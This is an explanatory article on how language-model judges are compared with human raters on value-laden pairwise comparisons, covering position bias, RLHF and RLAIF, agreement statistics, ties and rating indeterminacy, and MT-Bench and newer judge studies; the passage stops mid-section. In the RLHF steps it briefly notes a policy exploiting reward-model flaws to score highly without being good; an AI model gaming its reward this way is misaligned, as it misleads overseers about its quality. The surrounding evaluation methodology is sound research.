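# Agreement Between Language-Model Judges and Human Raters on Value-Laden Comparisons

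## What language-model judges are asked to decide

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to compare or score texts in place of a human rater. (A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and classify text.) The texts are usually written by other language models. For example, two chatbots answer the same request, and the judge outputs which answer is better, less harmful or closer to a written standard. The human rater it replaces may be a paid crowd worker, a user of the chatbot or an expert in the subject.

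Developers turned to language-model judges mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of models that are now several generations old, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates that the gap is orders of magnitude.

A judge can score one text, put a whole list in order, or choose between two texts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls these pointwise, listwise and pairwise judging. Most of the evidence on agreement with people concerns pairwise judging, in which the judge decides which of two responses is better and answers A, B or tie. This question first became standard for human raters because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two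 answers than to write an ideal one.

### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented example, a woman pastes in the eulogy she will give at her mother's funeral the next morning and asks a chatbot whether it is good enough. The draft runs to eleven minutes, with a long passage in the middle about a family quarrel over the sale of a house. Two responses are available, and neither contains a factual error. The candid response tells her that the opening is lovely, but that the eulogy is too long and the passage about the house will make some of the mourners wince. It supplies a six-minute version without the quarrel. The gentle response tells her that everyone in the room will hear how much she loved her mother, that she can read the eulogy as it stands, and that she should try to sleep.

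To get a verdict from a judge, a developer writes a prompt. In the layout that Lee and colleagues used, the prompt starts with instructions, followed by a few optional worked examples and then the request with its two candidate responses. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so the judge's next symbol should be "1" or "2". The model assigns a probability to each symbol, and the developer can read these to see how lopsided the verdict is. In a variant, the judge first writes out its reasons, and the developer adds them to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

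Suppose the candid response stands first, and the judge puts 0.74 on "1" and 0.26 on "2". Some of that preference may be due to position, so the developer runs the comparison again with the order swapped. This time the judge puts 0.46 on the gentle response, now first, and 0.54 on the candid one. Averaging the two runs gives the candid response 0.64 and the gentle response 0.36. The candid response still wins, but by a smaller margin than in the first run. If the judge had put 0.74 on whichever response stood first both times, each would have averaged 0.5, which would suggest that the judge had no preference between them.

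The second run is needed because judges tend to favour one slot over the other, which is called position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) credits the practice of swapping the answers and judging twice to work from 2023. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured position bias on 1,120 pairs of answers by counting how often the verdict failed to reverse when the order did. The share was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These are small or cheap models, and Lee and colleagues also found the bias worse in smaller judges, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe the strongest systems. Across the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a related bias towards longer or more elaborate answers was also strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones.

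The final step is to compare the judge's output with a human verdict. A rater reads the same two responses and, in this example, picks the gentle one. The usual scoring method rounds the judge's 0.64 to a vote for the candid response, then gives a 1 if that vote matches the rater's choice and a 0 if it doesn't, so this pair scores 0. The agreement rate is the share of 1s over a few thousand pairs, and most claims about judges are based on it. A different rater might well have picked the candid response, in which case the same output from the judge would have scored 1.

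### Comparisons with an answer key and comparisons without one

Some comparisons have an answer that anyone can check. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot responses, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should verify this with recent sources. The public record settles which name was right. (It doesn't settle whether the added caution is helpful or tiresome, so even this pair isn't checkable all the way down.)

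The eulogy pair, by contrast, is a value-laden comparison. The answer depends on which considerations matter and how much, so informed people can differ without anyone making a factual mistake. Two raters may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an edit or reassurance would better serve a grieving person.

Developers can often do without a judge for checkable tasks. A program compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code to test whether it works, and training can use that result directly. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and don't directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Developers need a rater or a substitute to assess those qualities.

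Because there is no answer key, language-model judges are tested against human raters. Liu and colleagues describe human evaluation as still the gold standard, and *Fairness or Fluency?* describes correlation with human preference as the common measure of a judge's performance. This is sensible because the judge stands in for a rater, so the first thing to check is whether it gives the verdict the rater would have given.

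But the human verdict serves a different purpose in the two kinds of comparison. On the South African president, a rater's label is a convenient substitute for the record, and when judge and rater differ, one can look up which of them was wrong. On the eulogy there is nothing to look up, and a mismatch counts against the judge because the testers decided beforehand to use the human verdict as the reference. That may be the best available convention, but it makes the choice of raters and items matter much more than it would in a test of arithmetic. In their test on summaries, for instance, Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence, which is a reasonable way to get clean labels but also removes the comparisons people hesitate over.

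The wording of the question also affects which response is preferred. Lee and colleagues took their dialogue comparisons from a dataset collected by the AI developer Anthropic, in which raters answered one of two questions: which response is more informative and honest, or which is safer. For the eulogy pair, the first question favors the candid response almost by definition. Under the second, a rater might worry about how sharp criticism would affect someone in mourning and choose the gentle response. Whoever writes the question therefore makes part of the value judgment before a rater or judge reads either response.

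### How verdicts become training

Judges' verdicts matter more because developers use them to train models as well as to grade finished ones. Developers first built the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), around human raters. It usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people, and continues in four steps.

1. **Sample responses.** The developer takes a prompt and has the policy, which is the model in training, generate two or more responses to it.
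2. **Label pairs.** A human rater reads two of the responses and marks the better one.
3. **Train a reward model.** This is a second model, which learns from many such comparisons to give any single response a score.
4. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that responses with high scores become more likely. A penalty holds it near its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough may find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model and earn high scores without being good.

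The third step rests on a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is good. The basic formula also assumes that all raters choose by the same underlying scores, which is a strong assumption for something like the eulogy pair.

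Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same four steps as RLHF, except that a judge supplies the comparison labels instead of human raters. The policy generates responses, the judge labels pairs of them, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. The judge's labels can be probabilities, which carry slightly more information than bare wins, and Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on the averaged probabilities. The invented probability of 0.64 for the candid response would train the reward model to score it about 0.58 points above the gentle one, a mild preference. Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. In that version, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rescaled rating serves as the reward.

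Either way, the verdict on the eulogy also affects how the reward model scores other responses. The model applies whatever balance of candour and kindness it learned from the labels to responses that no rater or judge ever compared, on prompts about medical results, job applications and failing marriages. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that a model does. They then ask how closely the replacement matches human judgment, and how its biases affect what the policy learns. An agreement rate helps answer the first question. Whether a better match on labels also produces a better trained model needs separate evidence.

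### Other work for judges, and what laboratories do now

The same pairwise question is used to rank finished chatbots. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge or a person picks the better answer, and the results of many such comparisons are combined into a ranking. Developers also use judges to score variants of a model under development, filter candidate answers and triage documents.

Labelling harm is one of the oldest of these tasks. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described training a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful outputs. People supplied a list of principles, and a model evaluated outputs against them. However, pairwise comparison doesn't always suit judgments of harm. To assess the harmlessness of their trained models, Lee and colleagues asked people to rate each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe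 and hard to rank.

A judge can also check a response, or a model's conduct over a whole conversation, against written criteria one at a time. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained a model to write research reports, a judge gave each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a rubric, and those marks became the training reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains formally why marks on each criterion carry more information than a pairwise verdict: they determine which response wins overall, but can't be recovered from knowing the winner. For example, a vote for the candid eulogy response might reflect its honesty, or just the usable shorter draft that came with it.

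Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, without proportions, among the techniques that shaped the model after its initial training. The month before, Anthropic had published a new "constitution", a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. It explained in the announcement that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train later versions. The announcement also lists balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult trade-offs on which the constitution offers advice. A Claude model ranking the two eulogy responses would therefore be doing a task Anthropic describes, on a kind of conflict the constitution is meant to address.

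People still compare responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, describes crowd workers selecting preferred responses and includes adherence to the constitution among the measures in its alignment assessment. Training also no longer relies on comparisons alone. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when the company trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training was standard RLHF on chat conversations. Anthropic has since added documents about the constitution, stories of AI systems behaving well, and worked examples of thoughtful advice to people in ethical difficulty. It still uses preference data, which its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists among the text used in reinforcement learning.

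Other developers appear to be moving the same way, though the evidence is second-hand. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria somewhere in training or data preparation, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a text-generating reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify. The survey adds that developers often only partly document these practices.

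The agreement rate therefore matters more than a quality-control statistic normally would. Writers on AI safety have long argued that human values are too complex to write down, because any list short enough to finish will omit something people care about. A judge that agrees with people seems like a working substitute for the list. For example, nobody has to specify how much candour a grieving daughter can use on the night before a funeral if the judge picks the response people would pick, and keeps doing so across millions of other comparisons. Does a high agreement rate show that the judge encodes these unwritten values in a usable form?

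## How an agreement figure is computed

The agreement rate between a language-model judge and human raters depends partly on how testers compute it. They decide whose verdict counts as the human verdict, how to treat ties, and whether to correct for agreement by chance. The treatment of ties alone can change the rate from 85% to 66%.

### From probabilities to matches

As in the eulogy example, the tester rounds the judge's averaged probabilities to a single vote, called a hard label, and counts how often it matches the rater's choice. Written as a formula, with no correction for chance, this is

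agreement rate = (1/D) × Σᵢ 1[jᵢ = hᵢ],

where D is the number of pairs, jᵢ is the response to which the judge gave the higher probability on pair i, and hᵢ is the response the human rater chose. The bracket contributes 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Rounding a judge's probabilities to a single choice discards its confidence. Over 100 pairs, one judge might assign 0.99 to the rater's choice in 85 cases and favour the other response by 0.51 to 0.49 in the remaining 15. A second judge might barely favour the rater's choice in the 85 and assign 0.99 to the other response in the 15. Both have an agreement figure of 85%, but a reward model trained on the unrounded probabilities, like that of Lee and colleagues, would probably be much worse with the second judge.

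An agreement figure also depends on whether the judge is compared with individual raters or with their majority verdict. Suppose three people read the eulogy pair, and two of them choose the candid response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of judges, defines agreement as the probability that a randomly drawn judge and a randomly drawn human give the same verdict on a randomly drawn question. By that rule, a judge that picks the candid response scores two-thirds on this pair, the highest possible score. The paper also measures agreement with the majority label, the verdict most raters gave. By that rule, the same judge scores 1. When the raters split evenly, a judge that sides with either half gets half a point.

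### What ties do

Suppose a judge and a rater each give verdicts on 100 pairs, and each verdict can be A, B or tie. On 60 pairs both pick a winner, and on 51 of those they pick the same one. On the other 40 pairs at least one calls a tie, and on 15 of those both do. If the tester drops every pair with a tie, the agreement rate is 51/60, or 85%. If the tester keeps them all, it is (51 + 15)/100, or 66%.

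Part of the gap is due to luck, because two parties guessing at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. But that doesn't account for all of it. Measured as a share of the distance from random guessing to perfect agreement, the 85% becomes 0.70 and the 66% becomes 0.49. (The invented counts imitate a real case: for GPT-4 on the MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues reported 85% without ties and 66% with them.)

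Dropping ties makes sense if the question is whether the judge picks the right winner when there is one. It is riskier for value-laden comparisons, because the pairs that people call ties probably include many where the considerations are closely balanced. It also inflates the agreement figure of a judge that rarely picks a winner. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-3.5's agreement was four points below GPT-4's when ties were dropped, but ten points below when they were included.

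The number of ties depends on the instructions as well as the responses. Zheng and colleagues told their MT-Bench raters to "use the tie button sparsely" and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. Both rules reduce the number of recorded ties.

Position bias creates another kind of tie. Suppose a judge gives the candid eulogy response 0.74 when it appears first and 0.46 when it appears second. Lee and colleagues' method averages these to 0.60 and records a vote for the candid response. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the judge preferred the same response in both orders, so under their rule this pair is a tie and is left out of the figure that excludes ties. The same outputs can therefore count as a match, count as a mismatch or be excluded, depending on the method.

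### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the usual correction for two parties:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate the two parties would reach by chance if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the items. It equals the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two parties' frequencies for that label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below that rate.

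The table works through two invented sets of 200 responses that a judge and a rater have each marked harmless or harmful.

| | Labels evenly split | Both call 90% harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmless | 85 | 165 |
| Both say harmful | 85 | 5 |
| Only the rater says harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
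| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

With evenly split labels, the judge finds 85 of the 100 responses that the rater called harmful. With skewed labels it finds only 5 of 20, which is a poor result for a safety filter, but the agreement rate does not show this difference. A judge that labeled every response "harmless" would reach 90% agreement on the skewed set, with a kappa of 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of items. A judge that catches 85% of the responses the rater calls harmful and passes 85% of those the rater calls harmless has a kappa of 0.70 on an evenly split set. If the rater calls only 10% of responses harmful, the same judge with the same error rates gets about 0.46. A lower kappa on a new dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse judge, and comparing kappas across datasets with different proportions of harmful material can be misleading. The four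 counts in the table are more informative than any single figure computed from them.

For pairwise comparisons, correcting for chance often adds no information. If the tester shuffles the order of the answers, human raters will choose "1" about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. But shuffling can hide another kind of skew. Suppose every pair sets a strong chatbot against a weak one, and people prefer the strong one 90% of the time. A judge that always picks the strong one because it recognises its style will also agree with people 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0.80 if the choices are labelled by position, but 0 if they are labelled by chatbot.

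### Several raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, one takes every possible pair of raters and finds the share of pairs that agree. If nₖ of the n raters chose label k, that share is

Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1).

If three raters choose A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so the item scores 1/3. A unanimous item scores 1. Suppose half the items in a set are unanimous and half split two to one, with A and B equally common overall. The average score is 2/3, the agreement expected by chance is 1/2, and Fleiss' kappa is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 0.33. Every item still has a majority label, so a judge could match the majority on 100% of the items even though the raters' kappa is 0.33.

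Fleiss' kappa in its standard form needs the same number of ratings on every item, and treats all mismatches as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha relaxes both requirements. It counts disagreement instead of agreement,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by luck),

and allows for missing ratings and for a choice of how to measure the distance between two labels. For scores from 1 to 10, a common choice is the squared difference, under which a 7 against an 8 costs 1 and a 2 against a 9 costs 49.

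Both statistics can mislead if the tester treats the judge as one more member of a human panel. Five human raters and one judge make fifteen pairs, ten of which are pairs of humans. The result mostly measures how well the humans agree with each other, and a bad judge would lower it only somewhat.

### Scores and correlation

A judge that gives scores instead of choosing between responses needs a different measure. When Lee and colleagues had a model rate responses from 1 to 10, they multiplied each possible rating by the probability the model gave it and added the results, so a 50% probability for 7 and 50% for 8 produced a score of 7.5. A fractional score will rarely equal a human's whole-number rating, even if the two are close.

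Testers tend to report a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relation between the scores fits a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings.

Correlation does not reveal a difference in standards between a judge and a person. Suppose a person scores four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 for harmlessness, and a judge scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is 1, but the two never give the same score. If the developer releases anything that scores 6 or more, the person would release two of the responses and the judge all four. Correlation is therefore a fair test of a judge only if the judge will rank responses rather than apply a threshold.

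The agreement figure also depends on whether the tester correlates scores for single responses or each chatbot's average score. Averaging over hundreds of responses cancels many of the judge's errors, so a judge can rank ten chatbots almost exactly as people do while often disagreeing with them about particular responses. RLAIF uses the verdicts on particular responses, so a correlation between chatbot rankings is weak evidence that a judge is fit to supply training labels.

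### Items on which people split

All of these measures can be computed against a single reference label, which is awkward if the raters didn't agree on one. An alternative is to compare the spread of human verdicts with the spread of the model's. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this for 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online advice forum, on which commenters had given 51,776 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", or 32 per dilemma on average. They prompted each model as many times as there were human verdicts on the dilemma, and computed

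Δ = | share of humans saying "acceptable" − share of model samples saying "acceptable" |.

A Δ of 0 means the shares are identical, and a Δ of 1 means all the people gave one answer and the model always gave the other.

This measure can rank models in the opposite order from majority labels. Suppose 20 of 32 commenters call an action acceptable. A model that returns "acceptable" in all 32 samples matches the majority label, but its Δ is 12/32, or 0.38. A model that returns "acceptable" in 15 of 32 samples has a Δ of only 0.16, even though its most common verdict, "unacceptable", doesn't match the majority label. The first model is better if the developer wants a single ruling, and the second is better if the model's answers are supposed to reflect how far people differ.

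Russo and colleagues also recorded each dilemma's consensus level, the share of commenters who gave the majority verdict. It ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity, and is 0.63 in the example. If a model always gives the majority verdict, its Δ equals one minus the consensus level, so its score is worse on more contested dilemmas even though it always matches the majority label.

Small samples can produce differences on the distributional measure by chance. If people and model were both truly split fifty-fifty on a dilemma, 32 verdicts from each would still give a Δ of about 0.10 on average. The model's spread also depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same output every time, so it can hardly reproduce a split. Russo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the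 results for 1, which were better. Even when the shares match, it isn't obvious that randomness in one model's wording is the same sort of thing as disagreement among 32 people.

### When a rater could defend more than one verdict

The distributional measure still assumes that each person has one verdict. But someone reading the eulogy pair may think that either response is reasonable, depending on how the woman takes criticism. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid readings, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one anyway. A tie button helps only a little, because a tie might mean that the responses are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that which is better depends on the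 circumstances.

Forced choice can lead a tester to pick the wrong judge, as in this invented example. Human raters and two language-model judges assess whether a comment is toxic. Each judge's percentages come from running it many times.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Answers "toxic" if forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
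| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge X | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge Y | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Judge X matches the human raters exactly on which answers are reasonable, but when both are, the raters choose "not toxic" and Judge X chooses "toxic". Judge Y's forced-choice percentages match the raters', even though it treats only one answer as reasonable in each run. A tester with only forced-choice data would pick Judge Y, whether comparing majority labels or distributions. But if a website wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, the human raters and Judge X would remove this one, and Judge Y would leave it up.

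More forced-choice data wouldn't solve the problem. In the paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices aren't enough to recover the set of answers they consider reasonable unless there is an option for every such set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. The alternative is to ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the ticked answers a response set.

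The published paper tested the approach on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The gap is typically smaller, but users of the standard method can't tell from its results when the gap is this large.

A case study in the first version shows the mechanism on real comments, though with models that are now old. The dataset merged "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody knew how many of the raters who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about that share. If no raters would have accepted both, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges, and its decisions to keep or remove a comment matched the human ones 61% of the time. If 40% would have, Mistral Small was best and matched every time,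 while Sonnet matched 42% of the time. Agreement with the majority label favoured Sonnet under every assumption, because the forced choices stayed the same. The percentages rest on assumed values, so they don't show which judge was better, but they do show that the agreement rate couldn't have settled the question.

Guerdan and colleagues also found in simulations that going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. Keep-or-remove decisions based on a single rating differed from the full population's on 30% of items. Where only forced choices exist and several answers are defensible, they recommend comparing distributions of answers rather than matching majority labels. The table above shows that this can still fail, but it keeps the minority verdicts that a majority label discards.

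### What a report has to state

A reader can't interpret "85% agreement with humans" without knowing who the humans were, how many of them rated each item, and whether the judge had to match one of them or their majority. The reader also needs to know how ties, skipped questions and reversed verdicts were handled, and how the items were filtered, if at all. Lee and colleagues, for example, kept only the summary pairs where humans chose confidently, which probably made agreement easier to reach. For labels such as "harmful", the report should give the full table of counts, and for contested items it should show how the human raters split on each one.

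An agreement figure should also be reported with the number of items and the number of runs. An 85% rate has a 95% margin of error of about nine points on 60 pairs and just over one point on 3,000. Repeated runs matter because a judge's scores can change from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that this variation made a single judge's scores almost arbitrary in the worst case.

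An adequate statement can be short, such as this one for the earlier example with ten times as many pairs: "We ran the judge once in each order and counted reversed verdicts as ties. It gave the same verdict as one randomly chosen crowd worker on 66% of 1,000 unfiltered pairs, and on 85% (82–88%) of the 600 where neither called a tie."

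## Agreement on which chatbot answer is better

The claim that language-model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They compared the judgments of GPT-4 and two weaker models with human votes on chatbot answers, and concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the votes as test data.

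### The study behind "over 80%"

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all the questions, ranging in strength from LLaMA-13B, a language model with no training in conversation, to GPT-4.

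Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of anonymous answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Their instructions were much like GPT-4's prompt, which listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria and included an instruction to ignore length. GPT-4 matched their votes about as often as it matched 3,000 votes the study sampled from Chatbot Arena, where unpaid users typed in their own questions and voted by their own standards. Sharing a list of criteria therefore does not appear to have raised agreement much.

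| | Ties and reversed verdicts included | Only votes where both picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, MT-Bench | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two raters, MT-Bench | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| GPT-4 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |

The MT-Bench rows cover only first answers. For follow-up answers, GPT-4's figures were the same, and the raters agreed with each other slightly more often (67% and 82%). The averaging method alone can produce a gap like the one between GPT-4's 85% agreement with raters and the 81% agreement between two raters.

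The 85% agreement figure for MT-Bench excludes 484 of the 1,343 votes (36%), and the Arena figure excludes 37%. The published counts imply that GPT-4 and the human agreed on only about a third of the excluded MT-Bench votes and a quarter of the excluded Arena votes. Agreement on these votes means that neither picked a winner.

Leaving these votes out also makes other weak judges look almost as good as GPT-4, as it did with GPT-3.5. An early Claude model agreed with Arena users on 84% of the remaining votes, which were fewer than half of the total, but on only 53% of all votes. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small open model, Vicuna-13B, on 20,000 Arena votes. Its agreement with users was 85.5% without ties and 56.8% with them.

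Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict of "better". They expected that a modified prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but they didn't test this. The 85% figure is therefore evidence about helpfulness, on questions that include much maths and coding, and it would be a mistake to cite it for judgments of harm or ethics.

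### Close pairs

Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of chatbots and found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the two chatbots' win rates grew. These figures already exclude ties and reversals.

An example from the paper suggests why. Two models were asked for three ways in which a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B's answer repeated that the purchases increase the money supply, while Vicuna-13B's explained their effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Hardly anyone would prefer the first answer, so a judge doesn't need to share people's values to agree with them here.

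Under the formula that reward models use, agreement also falls as the gap between two answers shrinks. Suppose two readers score answers identically but choose with some randomness, independently of each other. If one answer leads by three points, each reader picks it 95% of the time, and they agree on about 91% of such pairs. If the lead is one point, they agree on 61%, and with no lead, on 50%. Agreement at the low end was 70% rather than 50%, probably because even when two chatbots are evenly matched overall, one will often answer a particular question better.

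An overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of pairs. If a judge agrees with people on 98% of lopsided pairs and 70% of close ones, its overall rate is 84% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 70% on a set of only close pairs. MT-Bench had many lopsided pairs. When GPT-4 graded the chatbots' answers out of 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.6 and Alpaca-13B 4.5, while GPT-3.5 averaged 7.9 and GPT-4 itself 9.0. Nine of the fifteen possible pairings include at least one of the two weak models.

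The 70% figure is more relevant to training because, in RLAIF, both responses usually come from the same policy, so neither comes from a better model. The responses in the eulogy pair are also close in quality, since both are competent and differ only in their priorities.

Zheng and colleagues ran one test that resembles the training case. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, and the early Claude model did so on 24%. A changed verdict isn't always a failure, because some of the answers were so alike that people couldn't have separated them either. But on about a third of the pairs, GPT-4 gave no stable verdict to compare with a person's.

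Stability also varied by subject. Verdicts stayed the same after the swap on 86% of maths and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. A stable verdict can still be wrong. In a separate test on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own solution to use as a reference.

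### What newer judges disagree about

Judges also disagree with each other on close pairs. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) investigated why. The study gave 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets to 21 judges, including recent open models such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma 4, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. On 11,524 pairs, or 23%, at least a third of the judges that picked a winner chose the less popular response. The share was about the same for pairs from MT-Bench, so those comparisons are still not easy to judge after three years of progress.

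Each judge chose an overall winner and compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth and factual accuracy. This let Cao and colleagues separate what a judge detects in the responses from how much weight it gives each attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the first plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the second more insightful. They seem to have disagreed about whether specificity or insight matters more.

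The study estimated the weights by fitting a statistical model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. Following instructions had more weight than correctness in Gemma-4-31B's choices, while empathy had more weight than correctness in the older Gemma-3-27B's. Each judge's estimated weights changed little when the researchers fitted the model to different halves of the data, so these differences aren't just noise.

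Judges can be expected to split on value-laden comparisons like the eulogy pair because they weigh qualities differently, but some of what looks like a difference in taste is a disagreement about facts. Among judges that chose different winners, agreement was about 91% on which response was more harmful, but only 66% on which had the more correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate.

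The 85.9% also depends on a strict filter. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which left 22% of the possible comparisons between judges that chose different winners. With a single order and no filter, agreement falls to 69.5%, and across all pairs judges agree no more often on attributes than on winners. Judges that choose different winners therefore usually agree on an attribute when both give consistent answers about it, but often at least one of them doesn't.

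There is little evidence that people behave the same way. Cao and colleagues had seven raters compare 23 pairs of responses, 21 of which were chosen because models disagreed about them. On those 21 pairs, raters agreed 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% of the time on the attributes. However, they answered only two or three attribute questions per pair, about differences the researchers had selected to be easy to inspect. They also chose a winner first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and disagree on the winner, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

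Changing the weights a judge gives to different attributes can change how well it matches a set of labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. On pairs held back for testing, the average match rate rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Fitting makes a judge follow whatever standard produced the labels, so the best weights depended on the dataset. Picking the wordier response matched the label 79% of the time in one dataset, whose labels came from an AI system, and 27% of the time in another, whose labels came from a benchmark's answer key.

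Without any adjustment, the best judge, Kimi K3, matched 72.7% of the test labels. Only about two-thirds of those labels record human choices, and the rest come from AI systems or benchmarks, so 72.7% isn't a rate of agreement with people. It also doesn't show that judges have become worse since GPT-4's 85%, because this test used different pairs and, although it left out those labeled as ties, it kept every pair on which the judge didn't clearly favor either answer.

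### Single answers and averages

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports how well recent judges agree with human raters, both on single responses and on averages for each model. The study mainly tests whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour (they mostly don't), which required people and judges to score the same responses.

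In the study, 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the 2,500 responses, and no judge scored models from its own developer. A group of 151 crowd workers rated 300 of the responses, about three times each. The judges and workers scored the same five qualities: guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), verbosity (elaboration nobody asked for), responsiveness (adapting to the user), boldness (originality and confidence) and deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment).

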